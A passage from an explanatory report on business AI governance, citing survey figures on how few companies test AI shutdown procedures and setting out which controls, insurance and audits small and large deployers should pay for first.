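Recent surveys suggest that many companies lack basic controls. ISACA (2026), an association for people who work in technology audit, security and governance, surveyed more than 3,400 professionals. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports more results from the same poll. Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) covers 950 business leaders, and Deloitte surveyed 3,235 leaders in 24 countries directly involved in their companies' AI programmes.

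| Finding | Share of respondents | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Have a documented process for shutting down AI and test it regularly | 12% | ISACA |
| Don't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident | 56% | ISACA |
| Don't know who would be responsible if AI caused harm | 20% | ISACA |
| Have a tested plan for responding to AI failures | 20% | Grant Thornton |
| Have a board that has set no expectations for AI governance | 48% | Grant Thornton |
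| Have a mature governance model for AI agents | 21% | Deloitte |

Respondents who named someone responsible for harm disagreed about who it was. In ISACA's poll, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the head of technology and 13% the head of information security. Only 36% said people approve most AI actions before they happen.

The share of organisations with a formal, comprehensive AI policy rose from 28% in 2025 to 38% in 2026, according to ISACA. But a policy is easier to write than to follow, and only a third as many organisations regularly test a way to shut their AI down.

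These figures are only a rough guide, because respondents described their own organisations and nobody checked their answers. A respondent who doesn't know how quickly a system can be stopped may have a colleague who does. The publishers also benefit if governance looks poor, since ISACA sells training in AI audit and the other two sell advice.

Confidence can also be misleading. In Grant Thornton's survey, 74% of companies that had fully integrated AI were very confident they could pass an independent governance audit within 90 days, compared with 7% of those still running pilots. Grant Thornton concludes that the fully integrated companies are ten times more likely to pass, but the survey didn't include an audit. Their confidence may come from better controls or from familiarity with their systems.

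### What to pay for first

A company should usually pay first for the controls that stop an error early, then for insurance against losses it couldn't survive, and then for outside checks on its work. The details depend on its size.

A small hotel's assistant might handle 100 conversations a day. At the airline's error rate and loss per customer, a 45-day fault would affect 18 customers and cost them $10,800 in total. Only about five conversations a day would concern refunds, so an employee could read them all in ten minutes and catch the first wrong answer on the day it appeared. An auditor would need 100 hours to read a month's 3,000 conversations, which at $100 an hour would cost $10,000, almost as much as the error.

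| Priority | Small deployer | Large deployer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name someone who can switch the assistant off, and try it | Name an owner for every control, and practise stopping each important system |
| 2 | List all AI tools, remove access they don't need and keep a separate backup | Build the inventory, keep full logs and block untested updates |
| 3 | Read every conversation on the riskiest subject | Review daily samples and set alerts for complaints |
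| 4 | Check existing policies, and buy AI cover if one error could bankrupt the company | Insure losses that would seriously damage the company |
| 5 | Read the vendor's audit report critically | Commission an audit of the assistant and of the internal controls |
| 6 | Pay for a certificate only if customers require one | Pay for a certificate if it wins customers or lowers the premium |

Large companies shouldn't wait to perfect the first three steps before taking the next two. The airline's assistant could make a serious error in its first week, so the airline should arrange its insurance before the assistant goes live. An outside test before launch could prevent that error.

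Pragati Awasthi of Drexel University recommends a similar start in ITPro: a register of AI systems with their owners, logs of automated decisions, and a check for bias and declining performance in any model that affects customers or employees. The European Union relaxes DORA's detailed rules on managing technology risk for some small financial firms, but still expects them to monitor their systems continuously, identify the suppliers they depend on, keep backups and test their safeguards.

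A small company may be unable to negotiate its own audit rights. DORA lets financial firms with fewer than ten employees and very low turnover agree to have an independent party appointed by the supplier do the inspections, as long as the firm can ask that party for information at any time. Small deployers in other industries could ask their suppliers for the same arrangement, but they would have to accept an auditor chosen by the supplier.

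A company's size matters less if its AI system can do great damage quickly. A ten-person company whose coding agent can reach its production database should restrict the agent's access, and keep a backup the agent can't delete, before paying for insurance or an audit.
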